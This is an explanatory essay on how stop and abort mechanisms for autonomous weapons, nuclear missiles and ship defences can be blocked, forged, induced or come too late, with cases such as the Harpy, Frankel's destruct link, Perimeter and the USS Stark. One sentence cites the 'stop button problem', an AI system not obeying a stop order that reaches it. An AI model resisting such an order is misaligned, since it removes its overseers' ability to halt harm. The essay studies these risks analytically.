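# The ability to stop an autonomous weapon as a military vulnerability

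## What it means to stop an autonomous weapon, and how an enemy can use the stop

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person taking part in each attack. For almost half a century, warships have carried guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically, and machine learning can now give drones and ground weapons similar autonomy in far messier surroundings. Armed forces that buy such weapons mostly want to keep a stop, meaning any way for people to prevent, abort or suspend the weapon's action after switching it on. But an enemy may be able to trigger the stop or keep it from working.

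A loitering munition illustrates the problem. It is a small uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes the premise as a missile that gains accuracy by slowing down. Suppose a crew sends one to look for an air-defence vehicle, and twenty minutes later, over enemy ground, the radio link goes dead. The cause might be a hill, a broken antenna or a jammer. The crew may have been about to approve an attack, or to abort because a bus had just pulled up beside the vehicle. The munition will now either carry on and attack or give up, depending on what its designers chose long before. An enemy with a jammer can exploit either design, by driving away a munition that gives up when it loses the link or by preventing the crew from calling back one that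 carries on.

### The kinds of stop

People can stop an autonomous weapon at several points between planning and impact. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how people can exercise control by setting the weapon's parameters, choosing where to use it, and intervening during use. Only intervention during use requires a working communications link or a person next to the weapon.

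The earliest stop is a limit of time or area that the crew sets before launch. Wood (2026), writing in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, gives the example of a weapon programmed to deactivate itself after an hour, and points out that a weapon with a range of five miles will not hit a city fifty miles away. In another of his examples, an anti-tank weapon that works by radar, sound and ground vibration may distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it out only at night, when tanks are still out but farm vehicles are not. An enemy cannot jam a timer, but a timer also provides no new information, and the limit reflects only what the crew knew when they set it.

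An operator can also stop some weapons simply by not approving an attack. The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to a holding area and circles there while an operator looks through its camera, picks a target and orders the attack. It does not attack without that order.

The operator can also send an abort order, called a "wave-off". A Harop crew can break off an attack and use the same munition for another attempt, which an artillery crew cannot do with a shell. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 types of loitering munition and reported that makers advertise most of the existing ones as having a human who authorises strikes and can wave them off. They relied on open sources, many of them company brochures, and could not check how crews use these weapons in combat, so the catalogue is better evidence of what armies want to buy than of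 what happens there.

On standby, a weapon is powered up with its sensors running but cannot fire until someone changes the setting. This suits weapons that stand among friendly ships and aircraft. However, ending the pause takes a second order, which may also fail to arrive. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from the drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, warns that if a pilot pauses the aircraft in mid-flight with the automatic response to a lost link switched off, and the link then fails, the aircraft stays on hold and the pilot can issue no new commands.

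When nobody can send the weapon a command, it follows its lost-link rule, which is what designers or operators have programmed it to do if it loses contact with the operator. The two basic versions are fail-stop, under which the weapon ceases the attack, and fail-continue, under which it carries on within limits that people set beforehand. DeltaQuad's tactical drone uses a version of fail-continue by default. It continues its mission plan, because crews who fly it with the "stealth switch" on expect to lose contact. Another setting on the same menu cuts the motors, which makes the drone fall out of the sky, so somebody has to choose a setting before take-off.

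### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds a target, selects it and fires. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon starts attacks by itself and a person can override them. With a human out of the loop (Wood writes "off the loop"), nobody can approve or override an attack once the weapon is on its way.

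Israel Aerospace Industries describes its Harop as having a human in the loop. The company's older Harpy is the usual example of a weapon without one. Its crew gives it an area and a set of radar frequencies, and it circles for up to nine hours, searching for a matching radar. When it finds one, it can dive on the target with no further human decision. But the distinction between the two weapons is not firm. In the early 2000s the company developed a datalink for the Harpy so that people could designate its targets remotely, and Bode and Watts note that outsiders cannot verify when crews run either weapon in its autonomous mode.

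The three terms describe a weapon whose communications work. If the enemy cuts the link, a fail-continue weapon with a human on the loop becomes a weapon with a human out of the loop, and a weapon that needs approval for each attack can no longer attack. The enemy can therefore change a weapon's category in mid-flight, and the "human on the loop" promised in a procurement document is there only while the link works.

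Even with an intact radio link, a supervisor may not be able to stop the weapon in time. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) lists the factors that determine whether a manual override is useful: the delay on the connection, how easily the supervisor can tell that intervention is needed, and how easily someone who has been watching can start acting. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further. It contends that on-the-loop supervision fails under realistic conditions because operators come to trust the machine and have too little time to do anything else. Overtrust and lack of time are problems even without an enemy, and an enemy makes both worse.

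### Four ways to exploit a stop

Most attacks on a stop begin with jamming or spoofing. Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies a receiver uses, until it can no longer pick out the real message. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as an imitation of the satellite signals that a drone uses to work out its position.

An enemy jammer has an advantage over the control station when it is closer to the weapon, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. If the control station is 40 kilometres from the weapon and an equally powerful jammer is 2 kilometres from it, the jammer's signal arrives (40 ÷ 2)² = 400 times as strong. Engineers can reduce this advantage with antennas that ignore signals from the wrong direction and radios that hop between frequencies, but it grows as the weapon flies towards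 the enemy and away from the control station.

An enemy can profit from a stop in four ways:

- A blocked stop is a genuine order that does not arrive because the enemy has cut or jammed the link. A crew sees civilians walk into the target area and sends an abort, the jammer drowns it out, and the munition strikes.
- A forged stop is a false order that the weapon accepts as genuine. The enemy transmits an imitation of the abort command, and a whole wave of munitions turns away.
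- An induced stop is a halt that the enemy causes by creating the conditions under which the weapon is designed to halt itself. A radar crew under attack from a Harpy switches the radar off, and the Harpy can break off its dive and go back to circling.
- Late consent is a failure to act in time because a person has held the weapon back or has not yet approved. A missile closes on a ship while the gun that could shoot it down waits for an officer's permission.

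An enemy can gain by jamming a crew's command to abort a strike, although it sometimes loses because the munition hits its own forces. If the crew wanted to abort because the munition was about to hit civilians or the crew's own troops, the jamming causes a strike that harms the crew's interests. One such strike may persuade the crew's government not to use its remaining munitions.

US safety engineers have known about these dangers for some time. A briefing on uncrewed systems in the archive of the NDIA, the American defence industry's association, lists both "loss of communications" and "enemy jamming or taking control" as hazards. The second hazard combines two very different feats. Jamming requires a transmitter and some knowledge of frequencies, while taking control requires getting a false order past whatever protects the link, or breaking into the software. Schneier (2021) considers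 the software route in *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*. He expects that in a war, many subverted gun-targeting systems "could simply turn off and not turn back on again" rather than attack their owners, which would be enough for an enemy.

The effect of jamming depends on how the designers set the weapon to respond to a lost link. Jamming a fail-stop weapon produces an induced stop, because the weapon halts when it loses its link. Jamming a fail-continue weapon produces a blocked stop. If the weapon needs approval over the radio before it can attack, jamming produces a permanent form of late consent, because the approval never arrives. The enemy can use the same transmitter in all three cases and doesn't have to break any codes. No lost-link rule makes jamming harmless, so the designers have to choose which harm to accept without knowing whether the next lost link will be caused by jamming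 or by terrain.

A halt can still benefit the side that launched the weapon. A radar crew that stops a Harpy's attack by switching off its radar can no longer look for aircraft, and the Harpy may have hours of fuel left. While it circles, the crew must either keep the radar off or risk being attacked. Armies build such weapons to suppress air defences in this way. If the munition had only ten minutes of battery left, the same halt would be a loss for the side that launched it.

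### What authentication fixes

Authentication is a cryptographic check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. In a simple scheme, the control station and the weapon share a secret key. The station computes a short code from the order and the key, and sends it with the order. The weapon does the same calculation and compares the two codes. An enemy who lacks the key cannot produce a matching code for a false abort. Each order also contains a number that increases each time, so the weapon can reject an old abort that an enemy has recorded and replayed.

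Authentication, if done properly, prevents an enemy from forging a stop command unless they steal the key or capture a control station. The enemy's command would then pass the check, which tests only whether the sender has the key.

Authentication does not solve the other three problems, because none of them involves a false order. A jammed abort order never reaches the check. The Harpy that loses its target's radar signal has received no message to check, and an officer who is still deciding has not yet issued an order to sign. Some induced stops do depend on a different kind of false signal. If an enemy spoofs satellite navigation so that a munition computes a position outside its permitted area, the area limit will end the mission. Encrypted navigation signals help prevent this. But a weapon that searches for targets has to rely on what its sensors detect, and smokescreens and radar emissions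 carry no digital signature to check.

Authentication can also block a genuine abort order. If interference garbles a few bits of the order, the codes no longer match and the weapon's computer discards it, as it should. Error correction and repeated transmission reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If the weapon accepted unsigned emergency stops, more genuine orders would get through, but so would more forged ones from the enemy.

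All of this concerns whether an order arrives and is genuine. A separate problem is that an AI system may not obey a stop order that reaches it. Colijn and Podar (2025) call this the "stop button problem" in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

### Why some want a stop and others distrust it

Commanders want to be able to stop an autonomous weapon because the facts can change after launch, such as when civilians arrive, a friendly unit takes a wrong turn, or a ceasefire begins. Tan and colleagues write that an instant override may save the life of a civilian whom the weapon has wrongly targeted. Puscas writes that an operator's controls are for when other forms of control fail or events make the plan obsolete.

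The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Bode and Watts stress that these judgments apply to a particular time and place. Lawyers worry that a commander who launches a munition to search a large area for hours is judging a situation that does not exist yet. The ability to abort the attack lets someone judge again with the target in view. Official rules such as US Directive 3000.09 also address when a weapon must break off an attack.

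Engineers want a way to stop autonomous weapons because machines can go wrong. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) ties the ability to disengage or deactivate a system to the department's principle that military AI must be "governable". One of the dangers it lists is a system that causes unintended harm while completing its mission. Even carefully set limits on time and area don't help if the fault is in the part of the system that applies them.

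The officers and designers who distrust the stop mostly do not deny this, but they start from the battlefield conditions in which the weapon is supposed to work. If the enemy jams every link, a weapon that depends on its operator "goes inert", as Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it, just when its owners need it. The group favours more human control, so its concession carries some weight. It also recognises that losing the link leaves an autonomous weapon with no human fail-safe, and concludes that the cases for and against full autonomy rest on the same facts.

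Those facts complicate the paper's own proposal, which is for Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The exemption is hard to avoid, because a missile flying at about the speed of sound covers 1.7 kilometres in five seconds, which may be most of the distance over which a ship's last gun can hit it. For that gun, the required wait would make approval come too late. But the exemption also means that the human gets the least time where the machine is fastest, so the rule protects best in slower cases, where an attentive operator already had a fair chance of intervening.

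Wood gives critics of the live stop a more principled argument, that control can be meaningful without anyone watching. Soldiers lay anti-tank mines, fire long-range artillery and launch missiles that need no further guidance, and nobody thinks these weapons are beyond human control just because they can't be recalled. For Wood, control depends on whether the people who launch a weapon know its limits and choose the time, place and target types accordingly. This seems right for a short flight over an empty stretch of front, but the argument gets weaker as the flight gets longer. A shell is in the air for a minute or two, and much more can happen under a munition that circles for nine hours. Wood would presumably answer that nobody should launch it for nine hours over a town, and he does call for narrow limits of time and place. The disagreement is then about whether armies at war will accept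 such tight limits, and his argument assumes that they act in good faith.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers the objection that an adversary who knows a weapon restricts itself under interference will jam constantly to create a sanctuary. He replies that leaving the weapon unrestricted does not defeat the jamming. It "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and the weapon fires on evidence that the enemy has already corrupted. He proposes that the weapon lose only the permissions whose basis has failed, so that it might keep navigating and tracking but could not attack. This answers the objection that a jammed weapon must be useless, but it does not fully answer the one about sanctuary, because a vehicle that a munition may track but not attack is safe for the moment. The jammer must keep transmitting to maintain that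 protection, however, and a weapon can locate it by its transmissions.

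## Nuclear missiles that cannot be called back after launch

Decades ago, the US military chose not to build a way to recall its long-range nuclear missiles after launch. Officers who favored this decision argued that an enemy might learn to use the recall system. A ballistic missile doesn't pick its own target, so it is not autonomous in the way that a Harpy is.

### The destruct receiver on test missiles

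When the US military test-fires a long-range missile, a range safety officer tracks it and, if it strays, can destroy it with a radio signal that sets off explosives on the airframe. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) notes that an officer remotely destroyed the space shuttle's boosters after the Challenger explosion, and that another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile on a test flight.

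Armed missiles reportedly have no such receiver. Frankel wrote this of the US arsenal in 1990, and Allen and Levin, a retired Marine Corps general and a technology executive, write in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024) that it is still true. Frankel asked former officials, including two defence secretaries, and searched Air Force archives, but found no official study of the idea.

Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control*, a history quoted by Allen and Levin, that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put the destruct device used in test flights on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in mid-flight. General Thomas Power, one of SAC's commanders, warned that a recall mechanism "would create a fail-disable potential" for anyone with the right knowledge. A false destruct signal during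 a test destroys one missile with no live warhead, but false signals to the whole force during a war could leave the country unable to retaliate.

The policy is in tension with the Accidents Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to "make every effort" to render harmless or destroy any weapon they launched by accident or without authorisation. Frankel points out that the US government then deployed nothing that could do this to a missile in flight.

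### How a destruct link would work

Frankel, who had already argued for such a link in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988), set out the steps. A control centre would first have to learn that a missile had been launched. Radar or sensors near the silos could report it, and the infrared satellites that watched for Soviet launches could detect American ones too. Someone would then have to decide that the launch was unauthorised. Frankel wanted this power to stay with whoever held the authority to launch, and to pass down the chain of command with it. The centre would send a coded number by satellite to a receiver on the re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. It would also tell the target country where and when to look.

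The radio link is the easy part. Frankel assumed 50 separate codes, each repeated six times within ten minutes, and calculated that a satellite about 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the earth would need no more than 12 watts, about as much as an LED light bulb uses.

Timing is a harder problem. Allen and Levin write that a land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from the United States to Russia, and its engines burn for the first five. Explosives on the booster would be useful only during those five minutes, when the leadership might still be working out what had happened. Frankel therefore preferred destroying the warhead in space, halfway through its flight.

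After an accidental launch, the country in the missile's path would have to be convinced within minutes that the warhead was no longer a threat. The cheapest method would be a signal that disarms the warhead, but that country could not see that anything had changed and might retaliate. A conventional explosion would be visible on radar, though a suspicious government might think that the warhead had survived it. Frankel therefore also considered setting off the warhead itself at very low yield, far above the earth, where satellites could detect the X-rays.

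### Could an enemy steal the stop?

An enemy who obtained the codes could destroy a genuine retaliatory strike in flight, an example of the forged stop described in the previous section. Frankel answers this objection with several layers of protection.

He calculates the chance that an enemy could guess a code. Each code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. If the receiver allows *n* attempts at *N* possible codes, the chance of success is *n*/*N*. With 100 attempts, that is about one in 43 million for each missile. The receiver would also listen only briefly, so even a fast computer could not try every code.

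The codes have to change from time to time, and an eavesdropper could intercept each new one as the missile field sends it to the control centre. Frankel would hide the code with a one-time pad, a random key that both ends already hold. His example uses six digits. Suppose the new code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The sender compares them position by position, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and transmits the result, 010011. The control centre compares 010011 with the key by the same rule and gets back 011010. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the code from the transmitted number, because any code could have produced it with some key. This holds as long as nobody copies the key or uses it twice.

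The remaining risk is theft of the codes. Frankel proposes storing them in separate places, so that a spy at one missile field could affect only a small part of the force, and splitting each code so that no single centre held all of it. He admits that these measures would not eliminate the risk. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

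Frankel answers Bundy with a second number, the "disable code", which permanently switches off the destruct receiver. Once the leadership has irrevocably decided on war, it sends the disable code, making any destruct codes the enemy has stolen useless. He concludes that there is no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject the system on grounds of national security.

This claim is too strong, although the reply answers the concerns about guessing and interception well. The disable code works even if the enemy has every destruct code, but only because it removes the ability to stop the missile. A president can therefore have either the assurance that an enemy cannot use the codes to destroy a missile or the ability to abort it, but not both at the same time.

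This hardly matters in a peacetime accident, because nobody has sent the code that disables the destruct receivers and the country in the missile's path has every reason to let the destruct signal through. In a deliberate retaliation, the leadership could include the disable code in the launch order. The problem arises with launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Frankel sees a benefit in letting a president fire and then use the missile's remaining flight, about twenty minutes, to find out whether the warning was false. But the destruct receivers must stay on during that time, so if the attack is real, an enemy with stolen codes could use them to destroy the missiles.

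The odds of guessing a code also don't account for faults in the equipment. Missiles with different codes would probably share a receiver design, so one hidden flaw or one batch of doctored chips could disable many of them at once, as SAC feared. Allen and Levin acknowledge that their own version assumes electronics that nobody has tampered with. They point to physical protection at the US weapons laboratories and to better chip security, but don't estimate the remaining risk. They also suggest programming the codes immediately before launch, which would leave a spy little time. But in an unauthorised launch, the people programming the codes might be the ones responsible for it.

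Frankel shows that a destruct link need not be easy to hijack, and his case is strong for accidents in peacetime, but he doesn't show that a president could honestly be told there is "no risk". The idea has still come back several times. Former US senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices for American and Russian missiles, according to StrategyPage (2001), and Allen and Levin want the Pentagon to include a way of disarming warheads in flight in Sentinel, the programme to replace its land-based missiles.

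### Locks that work before launch

Most of the effort has gone into preventing a wrong launch. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began to put these locks on weapons it kept overseas in the 1960s, when, as Frankel notes, it already had 20,000 nuclear weapons. Some of the overseas weapons were on allied aircraft with foreign pilots, who could not arm a locked weapon unless they were given the code. The earliest locks had three-digit combinations. Later versions take up to twelve digits and are designed to ruin the weapon if anyone enters too many wrong codes or tries to wire around the lock.

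The locks are mainly for storage and transport. According to an article in War on the Rocks, technicians unlock them before fitting the warheads to silo and submarine missiles, and protection then depends on other codes and procedures.

A launch lock keeps the weapon inert unless a message arrives, which is the opposite of a destruct link's default. An enemy who kills the people with the codes, or cuts their communications, therefore delays consent to launch indefinitely.

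Nuclear planners use the term "always/never dilemma" for the conflict between two demands: a weapon should always work when the leadership orders it to, and never otherwise. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who judged it effectively "impossible" to meet both. Every extra lock helps prevent unauthorized or accidental use, but it can also fail and block a real order. Reviewing Schlosser's book, Blair (2014) concluded that the perceived need for usable weapons had overridden concern for their safety. Today's rules may give more weight to safety. An article published by the Arms Control Association says the Air Force requires safeguards in nuclear software that make it far easier to prevent a launch than to start one.

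### The code of eight zeros

The best-known example of readiness to launch taking priority over safeguards is disputed. Minuteman, the US missile in underground silos, had a lock in its launch equipment, and crews had to "enable" a missile before it would respond to their keys. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, claimed that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported his explanation that the Air Force worried more about delaying a real launch than about an unintended one. It also reported the Pentagon's statement to Congress that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

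In reply, Blair (2015) cited the technical manual in force in June 1973, which instructed crews to keep the eight code wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist instructed them to turn a switch to "enable" and had no step for entering another code. The checklist included such a step by March 1978. According to SAC's declassified history for 1977, the command had to take the enable code out of the launch centres to remove their "independent launch capability". This was necessary because SAC wanted fewer crews and was going to let one officer sleep on duty, which weakened the rule that two people must watch each other.

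The SAC history, as Blair quotes it, shows that crews already had the code they needed before 1977, which is the more important point. The evidence that the wheels stayed at zero during a launch sequence is the missing checklist step and the recollections of Blair and, he says, thousands of other crew members. The Pentagon's sentence could still be true if it means only that no crew ever enabled a missile for a real attack, but that would not contradict Blair.

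Blair also describes a much cruder way to stop a launch. According to the 1962 crew manual, one more error after a certain alarm could start a countdown, and recalibrating the missile would hold off the countdown for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, he writes, the remaining option was to park a truck on the silo lid, in the hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. He says this happened several times during the Cold War.

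### Britain's submarines

Britain has no permissive action links on its submarine missiles. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for policy on these systems at the Ministry of Defence, attributes this to the policy of "last resort". Every new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who may open it only after concluding, through a long procedure, that a devastating attack has destroyed the government and its communications. Nobody would then be left to send a code, so Gower infers that each submarine carries everything it needs to launch.

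Archive documents suggest that the Royal Navy's pride was another motive for having no lock. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), which reported on documents uncovered by the BBC, the government's scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman asked in 1966 for "ironclad" control over British weapons. The navy answered that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders. The published record doesn't show whether this pride or the last-resort policy mattered more. American naval weapons had no such locks either when Frankel wrote in 1990, and depended on human procedures alone.

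British ministers have said little about this in public. In 1978 the defence secretary told Parliament that nobody could use the weapons without the government's authority (Hansard, 1978). In 1995 a minister declined to say whether the new Trident missiles would have coded locks (Hansard, 1995). The Ministry of Defence later defended its safeguards after the BBC reported that a commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

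Those safeguards depend on people. Gower writes that two officers other than the commander must authenticate and decode the order. This protects well against a forged order or a commander acting alone, but there is no coded lock to stop a crew that agreed to launch without an order.

A destruct link doesn't interfere with a submarine captain's ability to fire. Frankel found that retired American submarine commanders were "implacably opposed" to launch locks but, if forced to choose, showed some preference for postlaunch destruction. The last-resort policy makes a destruct link difficult to adopt, because the code to disable it would have to be on board already in case London was destroyed. A rogue crew could use that code to make its own missiles unstoppable.

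### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

The Soviet Union prepared differently for the loss of its leadership. Its reported system, called Perimeter, would have moved towards launch if the leadership stopped communicating. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it mostly from interviews with former Soviet officers. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis, and light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt came within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour depending on the account, authority to launch would pass directly to duty officers in an underground bunker. They would launch rockets that transmitted launch codes to the missile silos while flying over the country.

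On this account, Perimeter was not fully automatic, because people still made the final decision. But they were duty officers acting without the usual chain of command, and probably with little information beyond the explosions and the silence. Some former officials said in interviews that the Soviet Union had studied or perhaps developed such a system but never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but did not make clear how much it did automatically. These accounts don't establish how free the officers were to refuse.

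An order to halt could stop Perimeter, but the danger was that this order could be blocked. A communications failure alone would not have met the conditions for launch, since the sensors also had to detect a nuclear explosion. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident during a communications failure, that might have met both conditions, and the launch would then have depended on the people in the bunker.

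A Soviet officer interrupted a similar sequence of events in 1983. A satellite warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Unlike Petrov, officers who took over from Perimeter would have had physical evidence of a nuclear explosion and no superiors to consult.

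### Why removing the stop may deter

A surprise attack looks more attractive if the attacker could prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders or stealing a set of codes. Perimeter and the British letters both remove that prospect. Gower points out that an adversary cannot rule out an order to retaliate, whatever the prime minister has written.

A leader may also gain by giving up the chance to change their mind. After a devastating attack, retaliation can no longer save the country, so an enemy might hope that its victim would hold back. Strategists compare giving up the choice to hold back to tearing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. This deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and Horowitz and colleagues note that a state can hardly prove what its software will do. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so it did not try to offer such proof.

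Former Soviet officers gave a different reason for Perimeter, saying that it was meant to reassure the Soviet leaders themselves. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of firing before they lost their missiles. British submarines gain time in a similar way. Because they are hard to find and could still retaliate after a prime minister's death, their missiles can stay at several days' notice to fire. A force without a stop is therefore not always the more dangerous one, since making retaliation hard to stop can leave more time before the decision to launch.

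American land-based missiles have less time. According to a paper from the Arms Control Association, a missile takes 30 minutes to reach the United States from the other side of the planet, and 15 from a submarine closer in. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch" (National Security Archive, 2019). Nobody could undo such a launch, because the missiles cannot be called back, the same feature that reassured SAC. Horowitz and colleagues add that Russian missiles no longer point at American targets in peacetime, but reportedly return to their wartime targets if they launch without a flight plan.

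The ability to abort missiles in flight could create a new danger, because a president who has it may be more willing to order a strike. Frankel suggests a leader might "play chicken" with missiles already in the air, but thinks history makes this unlikely. History offers little reassurance, however, since no leader has ever had the option. An adversary would see the missiles on its radar and have to decide whether to wait for them to be aborted.

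Frankel also observes that each side gains when the other installs a destruct link. An American link would protect the Soviet Union from an accidental American launch, while the United States would bear the risk of stolen codes. The United States would benefit too, because the Soviet government might not retaliate if it saw the missile destroyed. Still, this uneven division of benefit and risk is probably part of why neither government hurried to install a link first. Frankel proposed that the two countries launch the relay satellites together, with each side's secret circuits in a separate package.

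## Ship and missile defences held on standby: USS Stark in 1987 and Patriot in 2003

Guns and missile batteries that shoot down incoming missiles can fire without human approval. Their crews often prevent this, because a weapon fast enough to hit a missile can also hit a friendly aircraft before anyone notices the mistake. An enemy can't easily jam the crew's commands, since the crew sit close to the weapon and usually control it by cable. But the crew may consent to firing too late to stop the enemy's missile.

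### How the defences work

The Phalanx, which American warships have carried since 1980, combines radar and a gun on one mount. The radar searches for fast objects approaching the ship, and a computer picks a target and aims the gun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* (1987), the gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles that come within roughly a mile.

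The crew can hold the gun back by leaving it on standby or in manual mode. In manual mode, the radar tracks targets and should sound an alarm, but a person "in the loop" has to give the order to fire. Switching to automatic mode lets the gun fire at anything that fits its programmed criteria, and the crew are then "on the loop", able only to break off the engagement.

A Patriot battery does a similar job on land, over a much larger area. It consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. The computer classifies each radar track by its speed, height and path, and sends a coded radio challenge, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew can approve each launch or let the computer launch at whatever it has classified as a threat. They can also put the launchers on standby.

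Aegis, the combat system on larger American warships, gives crews a similar choice. They write rules in advance for what counts as a threat, then decide whether the computer waits for approval before firing or fires unless somebody stops it.

### How many seconds the crew has

Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives in about 67 seconds (20,000 ÷ 300). At 900 metres a second, it arrives in about 22 seconds.

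The crew can't use all of that time, because a gun with a range of 1.6 kilometres must be free to fire when the missile gets that close. Before then, people have to confirm that the radar contact is real, identify it and decide to shoot. In the table, these steps are assumed to take 5, 15 and 10 seconds, which would be fast for a crew that did not expect an attack.

| Missile speed and distance at detection | Time to impact | Time until the gun can reach it | Time left after 30 seconds of human work |
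|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s at 20 km | 67 s | 61 s | 31 s |
| 900 m/s at 20 km | 22 s | 20 s | 10 s too late |
| 300 m/s at 5 km | 17 s | 11 s | 19 s too late |

An alert crew can keep the gun in manual mode and still approve firing in time against the slower missile, but even an alert crew is too slow against the faster one. They have to decide before the faster missile appears, by choosing automatic mode. The last row shows that late detection is just as bad as a fast missile.

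The gun also needs part of the remaining time. It fires 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second, so each second of hesitation once a missile is within 1.6 kilometres means 50 fewer rounds fired at it. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 5.3 seconds, enough for some 270 rounds, while one at 900 metres a second leaves time for about 90.

### The attack on the Stark

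In May 1987 Iraq and Iran were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The American frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters there. On the evening of 17 May an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and called the attack a mistake.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out. According to its timeline, the captain, Glenn Brindel, knew about the aircraft almost an hour before the attack and told the officer in charge of the operations room to watch it closely. At about 20:50 the sailor who operated the Phalanx went to the toilet without telling that officer. At 21:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked for permission to send it the standard radio warning, and the officer answered, "No,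 wait."

Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. It fired its first missile at about 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew at first took for another vessel. The officer then saw that the aircraft had changed course and sent for the captain, who did not answer in his cabin. Nobody was operating the weapons console, and the ship's second-in-command was sitting in its chair, waiting to discuss some paperwork. At 21:08 the crew radioed two warnings to the pilot as he fired his second missile. The lookout's call of "missile inbound" reached the bridge and a sailor in the operations room, but not the officer who could have ordered the crew to fire. The first missile struck at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later, and the Stark never fired a weapon.

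### Why the gun was on standby

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, 1987). He also said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded, but the inquiry found that the gun was on standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual.

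An industry source also disputed Brindel's reason and told the Los Angeles Times that a crew could program the gun, in any mode, to look only for objects moving at rocket speed. If so, the Stark could have had automatic protection against missiles with less risk to slower aircraft. But a captain would have had to trust that filter with other people's lives, and Pentagon officials refused to discuss whether the Stark's gun could tell targets apart properly.

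The crew also had reason to doubt the gun. It had occasionally failed one of its self-tests, and the cause turned out to be a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it for calibration since 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas.

Switching the gun to automatic might not have saved the Stark unless the crew had also turned the ship. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the arc that the gun could cover, and the ship kept the same course from first radar contact until impact. In *No Higher Honor* (2018), Cox, the director of the US Navy's history office, describes the gun as "masked and not ready", meaning that the ship's own structure blocked its line of fire, and concludes that the operator's absence made little difference. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*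 (1988) says the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had switched it to automatic and turned the ship broadside to the attacker.

### How late the consent was

If the ship's radar had detected the missiles, Brindel would have had only about 60 seconds to respond, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987). This is a fair defence of what happened after the launch, but the crew had longer to prepare. The officer in the operations room learned seven minutes before impact that the aircraft would pass within four nautical miles, and the aircraft turned towards the ship four minutes before impact. After either event, the crew would still have had time to man the console, turn the ship and take the gun off standby, none of which required a decision to fire.

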